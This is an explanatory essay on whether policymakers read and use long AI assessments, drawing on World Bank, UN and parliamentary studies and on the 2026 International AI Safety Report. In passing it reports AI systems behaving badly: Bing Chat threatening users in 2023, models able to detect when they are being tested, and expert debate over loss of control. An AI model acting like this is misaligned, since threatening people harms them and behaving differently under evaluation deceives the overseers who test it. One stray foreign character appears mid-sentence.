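# Do Policymakers Read and Use Long Scientific Assessments of AI?

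## What counts as reading and using a report

Governments and international bodies commission long scientific reports on artificial intelligence to find out what the technology can do, what risks it carries and how confident researchers are about both. The best known is the International AI Safety Report. Ninety-six experts wrote its 2025 edition, and 30 countries endorsed it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) rates the report as the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy. Climate scientists have produced similar reports through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change since the late 1980s.

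The general term for such a document is an assessment. Clark, Mitchell and Cash define assessments in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* as organised efforts to gather selected knowledge and publish it in a form meant to help people make decisions. A long assessment runs from about fifty pages to several hundred. Its intended readers are policymakers, a loose term for elected members, ministers, appointed officials and their staff.

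That definition covers what a report is intended to do, but not its effect. When a report of several hundred pages reaches a ministry, we still need to ask who opens it, what they take from it, and how anyone outside the ministry would know.

### From the inbox to the decision

Receiving, opening, reading, understanding, citing and acting on a report are separate events. Suppose five officials in a ministry receive a report by email. The first never opens it. The second searches it for the name of their own country, finds two mentions and closes the file. The third reads the whole summary but comes away believing that researchers expect an outcome they had only called possible. The fourth, an economist, reads and understands two chapters but writes briefings without footnotes, so the report's title never appears in them. The fifth also understands the report and cites it in a consultation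 paper, but a month later the minister drops the policy for lack of money. A speechwriter who never received the report then cites it in a speech, having copied the reference from another government's strategy.

Scholars of research use have tried to turn stages like these into a scale. For *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) used one to survey social scientists at 55 Canadian universities and got 1,229 usable answers. Its six stages are transmission (the scholar sent results to practitioners), cognition (the practitioners read and understood them), reference (they cited them), effort (they tried to adopt them), influence (the results affected a choice) and application. Scholars reached a stage if they said it happened at least sometimes. The first stage excluded 361 people, or 29%, who rarely or never sent their results to anyone outside the university.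 Of the 868 who did, 800 thought that practitioners had read and understood their work, 630 reported citations, 460 reported influence, and 412, a third of the whole sample, reached application.

These figures deserve some suspicion because they come from the scholars who wrote the reports. They know whether they sent a report and can look up a citation, but they can only guess whether an official they don't know understood it. That may be why only 68 scholars dropped out between sending and understanding, while 170 dropped out at citation, which they can check. The scale is also cumulative, with each stage requiring the one before it, so it can't record cases where a speechwriter cites a report without reading it.

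### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Even the last stage, action, is not one thing. The usual scheme divides use into three kinds:

- Instrumental use: a finding or recommendation directly changes a decision or a legal text.
- Conceptual use: the report changes how officials understand a problem, and nobody can trace a particular decision to it.
- Symbolic use: officials cite the report to support, or to delay, a decision on which it had no influence.

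Much of the thinking behind this scheme goes back to the American sociologist Carol Weiss. Her 1979 paper *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* distinguished seven meanings of research use rather than three, according to AcaWiki's summary. Her problem-solving model corresponds to instrumental use, in which officials have a goal and research helps them choose the means. Weiss thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect this of commissioned studies as a rule, because it requires several things together: a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, an issue that depends at least partly on information, and clear-cut findings that arrive while those people are deciding and do not conflict with strong political interests. Long assessments of AI risk meet these conditions poorly, almost by design, because they are often written for many governments at once, with no single decision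 in view, about questions on which the evidence is unsettled.

Conceptual use is Weiss's enlightenment model, in which ideas from research seep into the way informed people talk about an issue. Weiss believed that most social research reaches policy this way. Conaway, who has spent a career between education research and policy, quotes Weiss's 1977 line that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems", and thinks conceptual use is far more common than instrumental use. Weiss also pointed out that wrong generalisations seep in as easily as right ones, and that a sensational finding can crowd out an important one.

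Two more of Weiss's models, the political and the tactical, make up most of what people now call symbolic use. In the political model, people have already taken sides and use research to support their positions. In the tactical model, the content of the research hardly matters. An agency might commission a study to deflect criticism, or ally itself with a famous researcher for the prestige. Boswell, a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh, complains that studies of research use overlook these functions because they assume that knowledge is valuable to politicians because it improves their decisions. Weiss was less dismissive of political use than the word "symbolic" suggests, since findings that already have supporters are more likely to make a difference. The other three models fit the scheme badly. In one, the existence of new knowledge leads people to apply it. In another,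 policymakers hear from researchers alongside journalists, lobbyists and aides. In the last, research and policy both follow the intellectual fashions of the day.

Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024) report in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* that legislative staff in the US Congress use science more often to back policies their office has already adopted than to work out new ones. They also studied scientists and engineers who spend a year in congressional offices as fellows, and expected them to use science more for open questions. The fellows had less trouble using science, but they split their use between settled and open questions in almost the same ratio as the staff, so a lack of scientific training probably doesn't explain the pattern. Not all of this is symbolic use in the strict sense, because a study that an office now cites to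 defend its policy may have helped shape that policy years before.

Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004) surveyed 833 government officials for *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research* and found that instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use all played a significant part at the same time.

### Who reads on whose behalf

In a legislature, the people who make decisions are often not the people who read the research. *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (Kenny, Rose and colleagues, 2017) describes how research moves through Parliament. In 2017 it had 650 members of the House of Commons, about 800 eligible members of the House of Lords, roughly 3,500 staff whom members appoint, and 2,500 politically impartial officials. Members of the Commons used the fewest types of research, and lack of time held them back the most. They and their staff most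 often chose statistics, while the impartial officials most often chose expert opinion and used a wider range of material.

*How researchers in UK Parliament engage with academic research* reports that Parliament's research staff were keen to get academic work through an intermediary, such as the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, rather than straight from academics, because that gave them some assurance of its quality. The US Congress has a similar division of labour. People interviewed and surveyed by Harvard's Belfer Center said that committee staff evaluate technical information, find outside experts and make decisions on legislation, while the Congressional Research Service, the legislature's in-house research body, quickly and effectively compiles what others have found.

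A member can therefore use an assessment competently without reading any of it, provided that someone along the chain read it properly. But a qualification can be lost at several points on the way.

### How anyone can tell

Download counts are the easiest measure to collect and the weakest evidence of reading or use. A server log records requests for a file, so it can show when interest rose and perhaps in which countries. But one official may forward the file to forty colleagues, and students, journalists and automated programs download reports too. The log also doesn't show whether an official read two chapters or just searched for a country's name.

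Surveys come closer to measuring reading and use because they ask the readers. Penn State's *New survey measures the role of science in U.S. Congress* (2021) describes a 68-question survey of 80 congressional staff as one of the first attempts to quantify research use in the US Congress. But respondents decide for themselves what words like "research" mean, and few people like to admit that they ignore evidence. When Kenny and colleagues asked 85 people in the UK Parliament whether research was useful in their work, 83 agreed. The respondents generally did not distinguish between types of research, and their use of the word included practical know-how and expert opinion. Their agreement that research is useful is therefore not evidence that any of them finished a long report.

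Interviews can reveal what no document records, such as who passed a report to whom and which chapter changed an argument. But interviewees rely on memory, and by then they know how the decision turned out. Observation avoids some of these problems, though researchers can only watch meetings they are allowed to attend. Kenny and colleagues used observation to follow two select committees, which scrutinise government, and two bills.

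Citation counts look more objective, and analysts can automate them. Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018), in *Does citation matter?*, tested their value using 86 documents about childhood obesity that government agencies in New South Wales, Australia, produced between 2000 and 2015. Only 40 of the documents cited any research on obesity. In those, the researchers could often tell only that a citation was there to support an argument. For instance, a 2012 plan cited a 1988 study for the claim that parents' involvement matters. Two papers were cited in eight documents each, with no sign that they were better than similar papers. Officials may have copied the references from earlier documents.

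Officials also used research without citing it. They gave obesity rates without a source, and a call for tenders described the results of randomised trials without naming them. Others cited a review but not the studies in it, or said only that "significant research" had taken place. The record was also incomplete, because 24 of the 86 documents were not public and the researchers did not look for ministerial and cabinet briefing notes, which confidentiality law was likely to cover. Citations alone therefore cannot show whether anyone read the work.

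Databases make the counting faster but don't fix this problem. In *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use*, Tunn, Alderdice and colleagues (2025) searched Overton, a commercial index of more than 13 million policy documents, for 110 articles on maternal and newborn health. The search returned 188 documents, but in 14 of them the article appeared in a list of excluded evidence. Those 14 are among the better signs of reading, since somebody must have looked at the article to reject it, but a raw count would wrongly treat them as evidence of use.

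A low citation count soon after publication also means very little, because policy documents often cite research years later. The median gap between an article's publication and its citation in policy was 183 weeks, about three and a half years. At that pace, the median citation of an AI assessment from early 2025 would come in the summer of 2028, when much of what it said about AI's capabilities would be out of date. Citations can come faster when a subject is urgent, and much of the newer research that Tunn and colleagues traced concerned Covid.

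Analysts can find some uses of a report that citation counts miss by comparing it with a later bill, speech or strategy and looking for shared wording. Newson and colleagues found an unusually frank example in a 2007 submission to a national inquiry on breastfeeding, in which a state health department acknowledged copying passages word for word from reports it had funded. Shared passages of that length are strong evidence that someone had the source open, but they don't show that the person read the surrounding pages or that the decision depended on the passage. Shorter shared phrases may have come from a third document.

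Experiments can test whether a text causes officials to change their views. A researcher gives one version of the text to some officials, chosen at random, and another version or nothing to the rest, then compares their answers to a questionnaire. If the groups are large enough, a difference between them can be attributed to the text. But the officials read it because a researcher asked them to, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have read it if it had arrived with their other work. It also doesn't show whether a changed answer would lead to a different decision once budgets and ministers are involved.

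### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Why do some assessments get further than others? The most influential answer comes from the research programme on global environmental assessments that Clark and colleagues describe. They first thought that the content of the reports, and the links between the people who produce an assessment and the people who use it, would explain most of the variation. After a first round of case studies they concluded that potential users must judge an assessment to have three qualities:

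- Salience: the information bears on a decision they have to make.
- Credibility: the information is scientifically sound.
- Legitimacy: the process that produced it was fair and took account of the concerns of those with a stake in it.

Users judge all three qualities for themselves, so the same document can satisfy one government but not another. One chapter in their volume examines why global assessments of climate and biodiversity had so much less influence in India than in developed countries. A step that raises one quality often lowers another. For example, bringing in less expert participants whom governments trust may increase legitimacy but reduce credibility. Clark and colleagues thought that an assessment needs enough of all three qualities, and that even this does not guarantee influence. They proposed this from case studies, for others to test.

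Other evidence is consistent with parts of this account. When asked what decides whether they read or use research, 88 people in the UK Parliament ranked the credibility of the source first and relevance second, though Kenny and colleagues could not establish how they judged credibility. In the Canadian survey, scholars rated how receptive their users were, a measure that included relevance, credibility and timing. This rating predicted progress up the first five rungs of the ladder. On the first rung, it mattered about four times as much as efforts to disseminate results or adapt them for users.

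Clark and colleagues also came to think that the report was the wrong thing to study. In almost every case, the influence seemed to come from the long process around it, in which scientists and officials argue over the questions, the data and the drafts. An official who attended those meetings may have learned the main findings before publication and never open the finished report. Download logs would miss that influence, and citations might too. Politics outside the process can matter as much. Another chapter in the volume finds that acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely because the political context changed, and much less because of changes in the assessments.

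## Download counts and surveys: who opens long reports

The World Bank and the United Nations both publish many official reports, and both have released figures on how often people download them. These counts are low, and critics of long reports have emphasized them.

### The World Bank's policy reports

*Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?* (Doemeland and Trevino, 2014) examined 1,611 policy reports that the Bank published in fiscal years 2008 to 2012. Most were studies of a country's economy or of a single sector, written to answer questions from a client government. The sample leaves out the Bank's best-known publications, such as the World Development Report. The download counts came from the Bank's website and covered the same five years.

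Nobody had downloaded 517 of the reports (32%). Almost 40% had between 1 and 100 downloads, 13% had more than 250, and only 25 reports had more than 1,000. The average was 110 downloads. The most popular, the Vietnam Development Report for 2009, had 2,955 downloads, and a third of those were of the Vietnamese version.

Some reports had no downloads partly because they were new. Reports from 2012 had been online for a year at most when the count ended, and 41% of them had no downloads, compared with 29% of the reports from 2008. Downloads of a few reports also rose late. One had 544 downloads in its third year, more than in its first two years combined.

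Doemeland and Trevino then ran regressions to see which kinds of report were downloaded more. More expensive reports were, but only slightly for the money spent. A budget of $316,000, rather than the average of about $180,000, was associated with 23 more downloads. Reports on populous, middle-income countries, reports covering several sectors and reports meant to inform public debate were also downloaded more. So were reports that the Bank's research department helped with, but the researchers may have chosen to work on the more interesting topics. The 17 reports that the Bank showed to journalists before publication averaged 208 downloads, against 109 for the rest, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for cost.

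Length is not among the predictors discussed in the study, so it is weaker evidence against long reports than their critics suggest. If anything, broad and costly reports did better, and those were presumably not the shortest.

The citation counts came from Google Scholar, which covers working papers and some government reports as well as journals. Of the 1,201 reports in the citation sample, 1,054 (88%) had no citations and only 54 had more than five. An earlier study found that nearly 30% of the Bank's research publications had never been cited. Bigger budgets did not bring more citations, but the 17 reports shown to journalists averaged 7 citations each, against 0.9 for the others, and that difference remained after controlling for cost. One report with two citations gained more than 50 after it was reissued as a working paper with a new title. This is only one example, but it suggests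 that a report can go uncited because of where and how it is published, even when other researchers have a use for its analysis.

In a blog post about the study, the World Bank said that all its knowledge products together had been downloaded more than 3.4 million times in two years. The 1,611 policy reports had been downloaded about 177,000 times in five years. People were evidently downloading a lot from the Bank, but these reports made up a small part of it.

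### The United Nations' reports

The UN Secretariat published more than 1,100 reports in 2024, nearly 20% more than in 1990. Reports have also become longer. Those written for the General Assembly, Security Council or Economic and Social Council average about 11,300 words, roughly a third over the recommended limit, according to figures the UN released in 2025. Nearly 65% of the 2024 reports had fewer than 2,000 downloads, while the top 5% had at least 5,500. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told member states at a briefing in August 2025 that one in five had fewer than 1,000, and that downloading a report does not necessarily mean reading it.

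Editing, translating and issuing an 8,500-word UN report in six languages costs $24,500. Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, gave member states this example at a briefing recorded in the United Nations' *Informal Ad hoc Working Group on UN80 initiative* (2025). At 2,000 downloads, that is about $12 per download, not counting staff time for research and drafting.

Guterres concluded that many of the reports are not widely read. That is fair if the aim is a wide readership, but 2,000 downloads would have put a report near the top of the World Bank's list. The comparison is rough because the two organisations counted over different periods and write for different people. The UN has 193 member states, so 2,000 downloads is about ten per country. For a report on the finances of a single peacekeeping mission, that may be more than the number of people in each country whose jobs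 require them to read it.

### How officials describe their own reading

Sorian and Baugh interviewed 292 US state officials between November 2000 and January 2001 about what they did with the health policy research they received. KFF Health News' *State Officials Often Do Not Read Health Policy Research, Study Says* (2002) reports the results, which appeared in *Health Affairs*. On average, officials said they skimmed 53% of the material, read 27% in detail and did not read 35%. These shares add up to 115% because the interviewers asked for each estimate separately. If the shares were scaled to total 100%, the share read in detail would be about 23%.

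The same officials considered 49% of the research irrelevant to their current work. They left only 35% unread, so they apparently at least skimmed some of the irrelevant material. Much of the時non-reading therefore seems to be a sensible decision to skip irrelevant research. When asked what would make research relevant, 67% said it should focus on current debates. They also preferred short bulleted paragraphs with charts to large blocks of text.

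The survey covered everything officials received on health policy, so it doesn't show how they treat a 200-page report. Officials also estimated their own reading, and they probably overstated it. As Felix and Miller argue, national surveys may also miss what policymakers need in a particular state, because some legislatures sit part-time or have few staff. An official with no research staff might skim a report that a colleague in a larger state would pass to an analyst.

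Later surveys have tended to ask about demand for evidence, and the answers are more positive. AcademyHealth's *Evidence-Based State Health Policymaking* (2016) describes an August 2014 survey of state officials that found strong demand for information and evidence. The barriers it identified included gaps in data and poor communication between researchers and policymakers. In the UK Parliament, nearly everyone who answered a similar question agreed that research was useful. These findings are consistent with the 2002 results, since officials can strongly want evidence and still leave a third of what they receive unread.

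### Whether few downloads mean little influence

The World Bank also asked the governments that received its work whether it had led to a change in policies, regulations or institutions. The survey covered 210 projects completed in fiscal year 2012. Governments answered this question for 113 of them, and said yes for 77% of those. Doemeland and Trevino warn that this figure probably suffers from serious selection bias, because many clients didn't respond and the leaders of the Bank's project teams could choose whom to ask. But even if none of the other 97 projects changed anything, the share would still be 41%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reports with few downloads have no effect.

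That 41% is weak evidence too. A ministry that has worked with the Bank for a year has reasons to be polite, and the survey covered technical assistance, much of which never produces a published report. Still, the survey shows why the website count could miss the most important reader. A finance ministry that asked for a study presumably received it directly from the team that wrote it and circulated it by email.

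The most important reader in a legislature may be a single member of staff. According to *Twitter Accounts Followed by Congressional Health Staff*, US congressional staff draft legislation and are responsible for bringing analyses to their legislators. A download by someone drafting a bill can therefore matter more than 300 downloads by a lecturer's students.

Whether a low download count is a sign of failure depends on what the report was for. About 49% of the Bank's policy reports had the stated aim of informing public debate, and for those a count of zero is close to proof of failure. About 55% had the stated aim of informing government policy (a report could have several aims), and for those the count is much weaker evidence. An institution can defend any report with few downloads by saying that the right person read it, but it should then be able to name that person, or at least the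 decision the report informed, and often it can't. The Bank's independent evaluators found that only 23% of its knowledge services included indicators for tracking whether they had achieved their intended outcome.

In the slides for the United Nations' *Follow-up to Mandate Delivery Brief* (2025), officials suggested combining download counts with information on whether delegates discuss a report, whether any action follows, and what its intended users say about it. This information is harder to collect but much closer to what member states want to know.

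For a long assessment of AI, a high download count would be weak evidence that officials read it, because the subject attracts so many other readers. A low count would be more worrying than for a World Bank country study, because an assessment written for dozens of governments cannot be handed directly to a single client. It would help to know which downloads came from government networks, but Doemeland and Trevino could not see where downloads came from because their software did not provide this for documents.

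### The argument for ending long reports

Moss argues in *Death to the policy report* that think tanks should mostly stop writing policy reports. Moss has worked at the World Bank and at the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington. Moss estimates that the full cost of a think-tank report is six figures, and that a flagship report from a large official institution can cost up to seven. Moss considers the money a smaller problem than the time taken from experts who could be doing something else. Many reports mostly repackage existing material, and some exist because a funder wants a tangible product.

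The evidence comes mainly from Moss's own career. An Africa strategy for the World Bank, published in 2003 at about 120 pages, took two people 18 months and cost at least $2 million. Moss saw no meaningful effect from it. Soon afterwards, Nigeria's finance minister wanted ideas for handling $33 billion of foreign debt. Moss wrote a two-page note proposing that Nigeria buy the debt back at a steep discount, using the terms Iraq and Argentina had sought as benchmarks. Negotiators used the note as their starting guide for a deal that saved Nigeria $18 billion. A senior US Treasury negotiator later told Moss that a long report would not have had the same impact.

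This example supports short documents, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The note made one proposal to a known group of negotiators who already had to make a decision, and Moss had tried the idea out on many people before writing it down. An assessment of AI risk usually has dozens of findings, many of them uncertain, and readers who have not yet decided what question they are facing. It would be hard to fit those findings into two pages without leaving out why they are uncertain.

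Moss accepts that long reports are useful for sharing new data or detailed technical analysis, and recalls a senior African official who was given a short report and demanded "the full report". Moss takes this as a sign that some audiences treat length as proof of credibility. The official may also have wanted to check something. A minister's adviser who reads in a summary that a risk is "likely" needs to be able to find out who thinks so and on what evidence, so this has to be written down. Not every summary needs a new 300-page report behind it. The Nigerian note relied on existing debt deals, and many summaries could similarly rely on published papers. But when a summary is the first attempt to weigh a scattered body of research, as with much of the evidence on AI, the reasoning behind its conclusions has to be set out somewhere.

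The UN's 2025 proposals included a compromise in which long first reports would be followed by shorter updates, dashboards or in-person briefings. In *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026), a resolution the General Assembly adopted that March, member states asked for more focused reports, with formats and lengths suited to their purpose. They also asked the Secretary-General to identify reports that the Secretariat could combine or issue less often.

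The UN Secretariat reviewed more than 600 series of reports and judged the large majority appropriate as they were. An official presented the results in July, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Ad hoc Working Group on Mandate Implementation Review* (2026). The Secretariat saw room to combine reports in fewer than 5% of cases and to change the frequency or format in about 10%. It expected to save about 700,000 words in the year, equivalent to about 60 average-length reports. The US delegate called the percentages "a bit underwhelming", and the British delegate also wanted more. Timor-Leste's representative said that a small country with limited resources struggles to keep up with the growing range of reports and meetings. The Russian delegate objected that cutting words does not in itself improve a report, and worried about the cross-references that would replace repeated material.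 A short update saves readers time only if they can easily find the longer document it refers to.

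## The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel's report

In November 2023 the UK government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the attending governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its risks. The UK commissioned the work, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first full International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out on 3 February 2026.

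The 2025 edition ran to nearly 300 pages, according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critical response to it. The 2026 edition has 220, according to *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'* (2026), an interview in the AI publication Transformer. The edition's references start on page 157, so the text is about 150 pages. The edition is shorter probably in part because the writers narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems, and dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright.

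### Who writes it and who can change it

A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, most of them from universities and research institutes. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to senior academics, civil society groups, companies and an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to the panel. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, which make many of the systems the report assesses.

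None of these reviewers has a veto. The writers consider the comments and act on them "where appropriate", and Bengio has the final responsibility. On the climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary line by line. Without that step, Bengio's team can finish faster and doesn't have to negotiate its wording with 29 governments, but the governments haven't agreed to any particular sentence, as a disclaimer at the front makes explicit. A government that "backs" the report has put forward an expert and lent its name, but it can still reject any finding.

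The writers also make no policy recommendations. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) noted the same about the 2025 report. Sections on individual risks instead close with the challenges for policymakers. The section on biological risks, for instance, leaves open whether governments should restrict openly available biological AI tools or support their development for medicine. But a minister could reasonably take one heading in the executive summary, "Layering multiple approaches offers more robust risk management", as advice.

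Avoiding recommendations presumably makes it easier for China, the EU and Saudi Arabia to support the same document. It also makes instrumental use hard to observe, because governments have no recommendations to adopt or reject. Any influence the report has will probably be mostly conceptual, which is the hardest kind to trace.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* makes a different criticism, that the 2025 edition concentrated on technical ways of reducing risk. This focus affects how useful the report is to policymakers, because a ministry cannot retrain a model but can write rules and prepare hospitals and power grids. The 2026 edition has a section on that kind of preparation, which it calls societal resilience.

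### From 220 pages to six bullet points

Few officials will read 150 pages, and the writers seem to have planned for that. The 2026 report opens with a single page of key developments since the last edition and a three-page executive summary. Each section then begins with a box of key information, usually about a page long. An official who works on biosecurity can read only the box or continue through the seven pages on biological and chemical risks. A separate extended summary for policymakers is more detailed than the executive summary but shorter than the full text. The press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), summarizes the report in six bullet points.

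The team also published two short "key updates" between the editions. In his foreword to *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update*, from October 2025, Bengio explains that the field moves too quickly for a yearly publication, with significant changes sometimes arriving within weeks. That update covered new capabilities and what they meant for biological risks, cyber security and human oversight. The second, published in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

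The updates only partly solve the problem of the report going out of date. The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, so its newest evidence was already two months old at launch.

### What happens to a finding about biological weapons

One of the report's most uncertain findings is about whether AI models could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. This finding appears in the full report and in every shorter version, so readers can see what each shorter version leaves out.

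In the seven-page section, Bengio and colleagues present mixed evidence. An OpenAI model beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. In one recent trial, models without safeguards helped people substantially more than internet access alone on tasks that stood in for the steps towards a bioweapon. Earlier trials found little or no effect, but they were small and tested models that are now outdated. Some experts think novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out the procedures.

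Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. OpenAI described its safeguards as precautionary and said it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic had not found definitive evidence in its tests that its model had reached the relevant threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would.

| Text | Companies could not rule out help to novices | Practical barriers may limit the risk | Companies lacked definitive evidence, and trials disagreed |
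|---|---|---|---|
| Section on biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Key information box | Yes | Yes | No, but it mentions that trials are difficult |
| Executive summary | Yes | Yes, in weaker form | No |
| Page of key developments | Yes | No | No |
| Press release | Yes | No | No |
| Transformer's article | No | No | No |

Every official version, including the press release, keeps the main qualification, "could not rule out" or a close equivalent. But a reader needs the other two columns to interpret it. A company might be unable to rule something out because its tests found worrying signs or because they were too weak to settle the question, and someone who reads only the press release can't tell which.

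The practical barriers get less emphasis outside the full section. In that section, some experts argue that the barriers are still significant. According to the executive summary, it "remains difficult to assess" how far they constrain people. The page of key developments and the press release omit them.

The largest change occurs outside the official documents, in Transformer's article. The page of key developments says that AI's scientific capabilities "have heightened concerns about misuse" in weapons development, while the article says they "have heightened the threat of new biological weapons". The report documents the concerns but finds substantial uncertainty about whether the threat itself has grown. This is only one sentence in one article, but officials read the news too, and many more of them will have seen coverage of the report than the report itself.

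The press release also changes the findings in the other direction, making AI capabilities sound more impressive. According to the page of key developments, AI agents can "reliably complete" some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. According to the press release, they can "autonomously complete" some tasks that would take a person multiple hours. The second figure is several times larger, but the press release omits "reliably", the word that made the smaller figure meaningful. Both statements can be true, because an agent may complete some long tasks and fail at many others.

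The pattern is different for loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The full section and its information box both include the extremes of expert opinion, from experts who take human extinction seriously as an outcome to those who consider such scenarios implausible. The executive summary includes neither view. It contains a definition, the judgement that current systems lack the necessary capabilities, and a warning that they are improving in relevant areas. The press release does not mention loss of control, although it mentions that some models can detect when someone is testing them.

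So a minister who reads only the three-page summary won't learn how bad some experts think this could get, or how strongly others disagree. The writers may, understandably, have wanted to keep the most disputed claims out of their shortest texts, but the disagreement is one of the report's main findings on the subject.

### Words for probability

The International AI Safety Report uses words such as "likely" in their ordinary sense, with no fixed probability scale. The climate panel ties such words to published ranges, a practice known as calibrated language. When Bengio and colleagues write that AI will "likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", readers have to decide whether that means 60% or 95%.

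The word "plausible" is even less useful for telling outcomes apart. According to the executive summary, it is plausible that progress by 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. A finance ministry planning for all three would want to know whether one is ten times as likely as another.

A scale would not have solved this problem for every topic. Experts disagree so widely about loss of control that any single range would misrepresent most of their views. For the 2026 report, the team added capability forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios, which range from stagnation to faster progress. In his foreword, Bengio presents these as a way to help policymakers understand the range of outcomes. The forecasts give numbers for some questions, but the scenarios don't include probabilities.

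### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report's central idea for policymakers is what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. If governments act early, they may entrench rules that don't work or even do harm, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious damage.

Both dangers arise in cases the report covers. Defenders find software flaws using many of the same methods as hackers, so broad restrictions on AI hacking tools could weaken the defenders. Governments may also need to prepare well in advance for a loss of control over AI, even though nobody can say precisely how likely it is or when it might happen.

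The passage is easy to quote selectively. An opponent of a bill can quote the warning that acting too early "can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", while a supporter can quote the warning that waiting "can leave society vulnerable". Either quotation would be accurate but would omit half of the point, which is that both courses carry risks. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank that reports on international policy, quoted both warnings in a single sentence of its summary of the 2026 edition, so lack of space is a poor excuse for quoting only one.

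*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives reasons to distrust the argument for waiting for more evidence. AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never released a public report on why its Bing Chat system threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and there is no data on an unprecedented harm until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

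Industries have also used demands for evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess the sources of three quotations that are hard to tell apart. One is from a doctor who testified to the US Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing an AI safety bill in California.

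Casper and colleagues want rules that produce evidence, and they don't conclude that governments should act without it. They list 15 goals for such rules and judge that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more.

They also quote people who favour waiting. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody has past data to calibrate estimates of the risk from human-level AI, so governments shouldn't base policy on them. Martin Casado, a technology investor, first wants to know what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. More narrowly, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors think a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy" to deal with it.

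The historical cases are weaker evidence than they first appear. Casper and colleagues chose disputes in which the people asking for delay turned out to be wrong. Scientists also had strong evidence by 1965 that smoking caused cancer, and there is no comparable evidence for most catastrophic AI risks. Casper and colleagues complain that five of Bommasani's co-authors had not disclosed ties to companies. That is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument fails.

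The two sides are closest on disclosure. Bommasani and co-authors also call for incident reporting and evaluation, although Casper and colleagues object that their proposal gives regulators no particular role in either. The evidence dilemma is most serious for rules that are costly and hard to reverse. A requirement to report accidents costs less and would reduce the shortage of evidence, so it makes little sense to cite the dilemma against such a law.

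Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor helped write the 2026 edition, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers. This may be why the passage gives roughly equal weight to both dangers.

### What governments did with the report

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report carried the name of the US Department of Commerce. In 2026 US officials commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version, as Bengio confirmed at its launch. It is unclear whether they disliked the content. The US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January, so the decision may have been part of a general retreat from international agreements.

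The decision probably changed little in the report's text, since American academics helped write it and the largest American AI companies reviewed it. The effect on the report's standing is harder to judge. The country with the most advanced AI developers no longer backs the main international assessment of their products, and a US official who wants to dismiss a finding can now point that out.

Other governments welcomed the report. In the press release, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised it as an evidence base "to take the right decisions today", but did not name any specific decisions. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword and described the report as useful for shaping national strategies. India was about to host the next AI summit, where the UK planned to showcase the report. Bengio told Transformer not to expect treaties from the summit, but thought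 it could help countries coordinate informally.

The Australian government's web page on the report, *International AI safety report 2026*, summarizes the findings and names Australia's panel member and four Australian contributors. Its page on the November 2025 update, *Second key update* (2025), is similar. These pages save Australian officials some reading, and they show that someone in the government read at least the summary. They describe the report but do not connect it to a decision.

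Policymakers may have used the report even though these statements don't show it. Most of the statements date from the launch, before anyone could have acted on the report, and a briefing note that relied on it would usually stay confidential. But the statements are also consistent with symbolic use, since a minister can praise a report's experts and evidence without having opened it. The clearest official citations of particular pages come from the staff work on California's AI safety law, rather than from a national government.

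### The United Nations panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the Assembly asked them for annual reports that inform policy without prescribing it. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026. It covers seven areas and is much broader than Bengio's other report, with material on health, agriculture, human rights, culture and child safety as well as security. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

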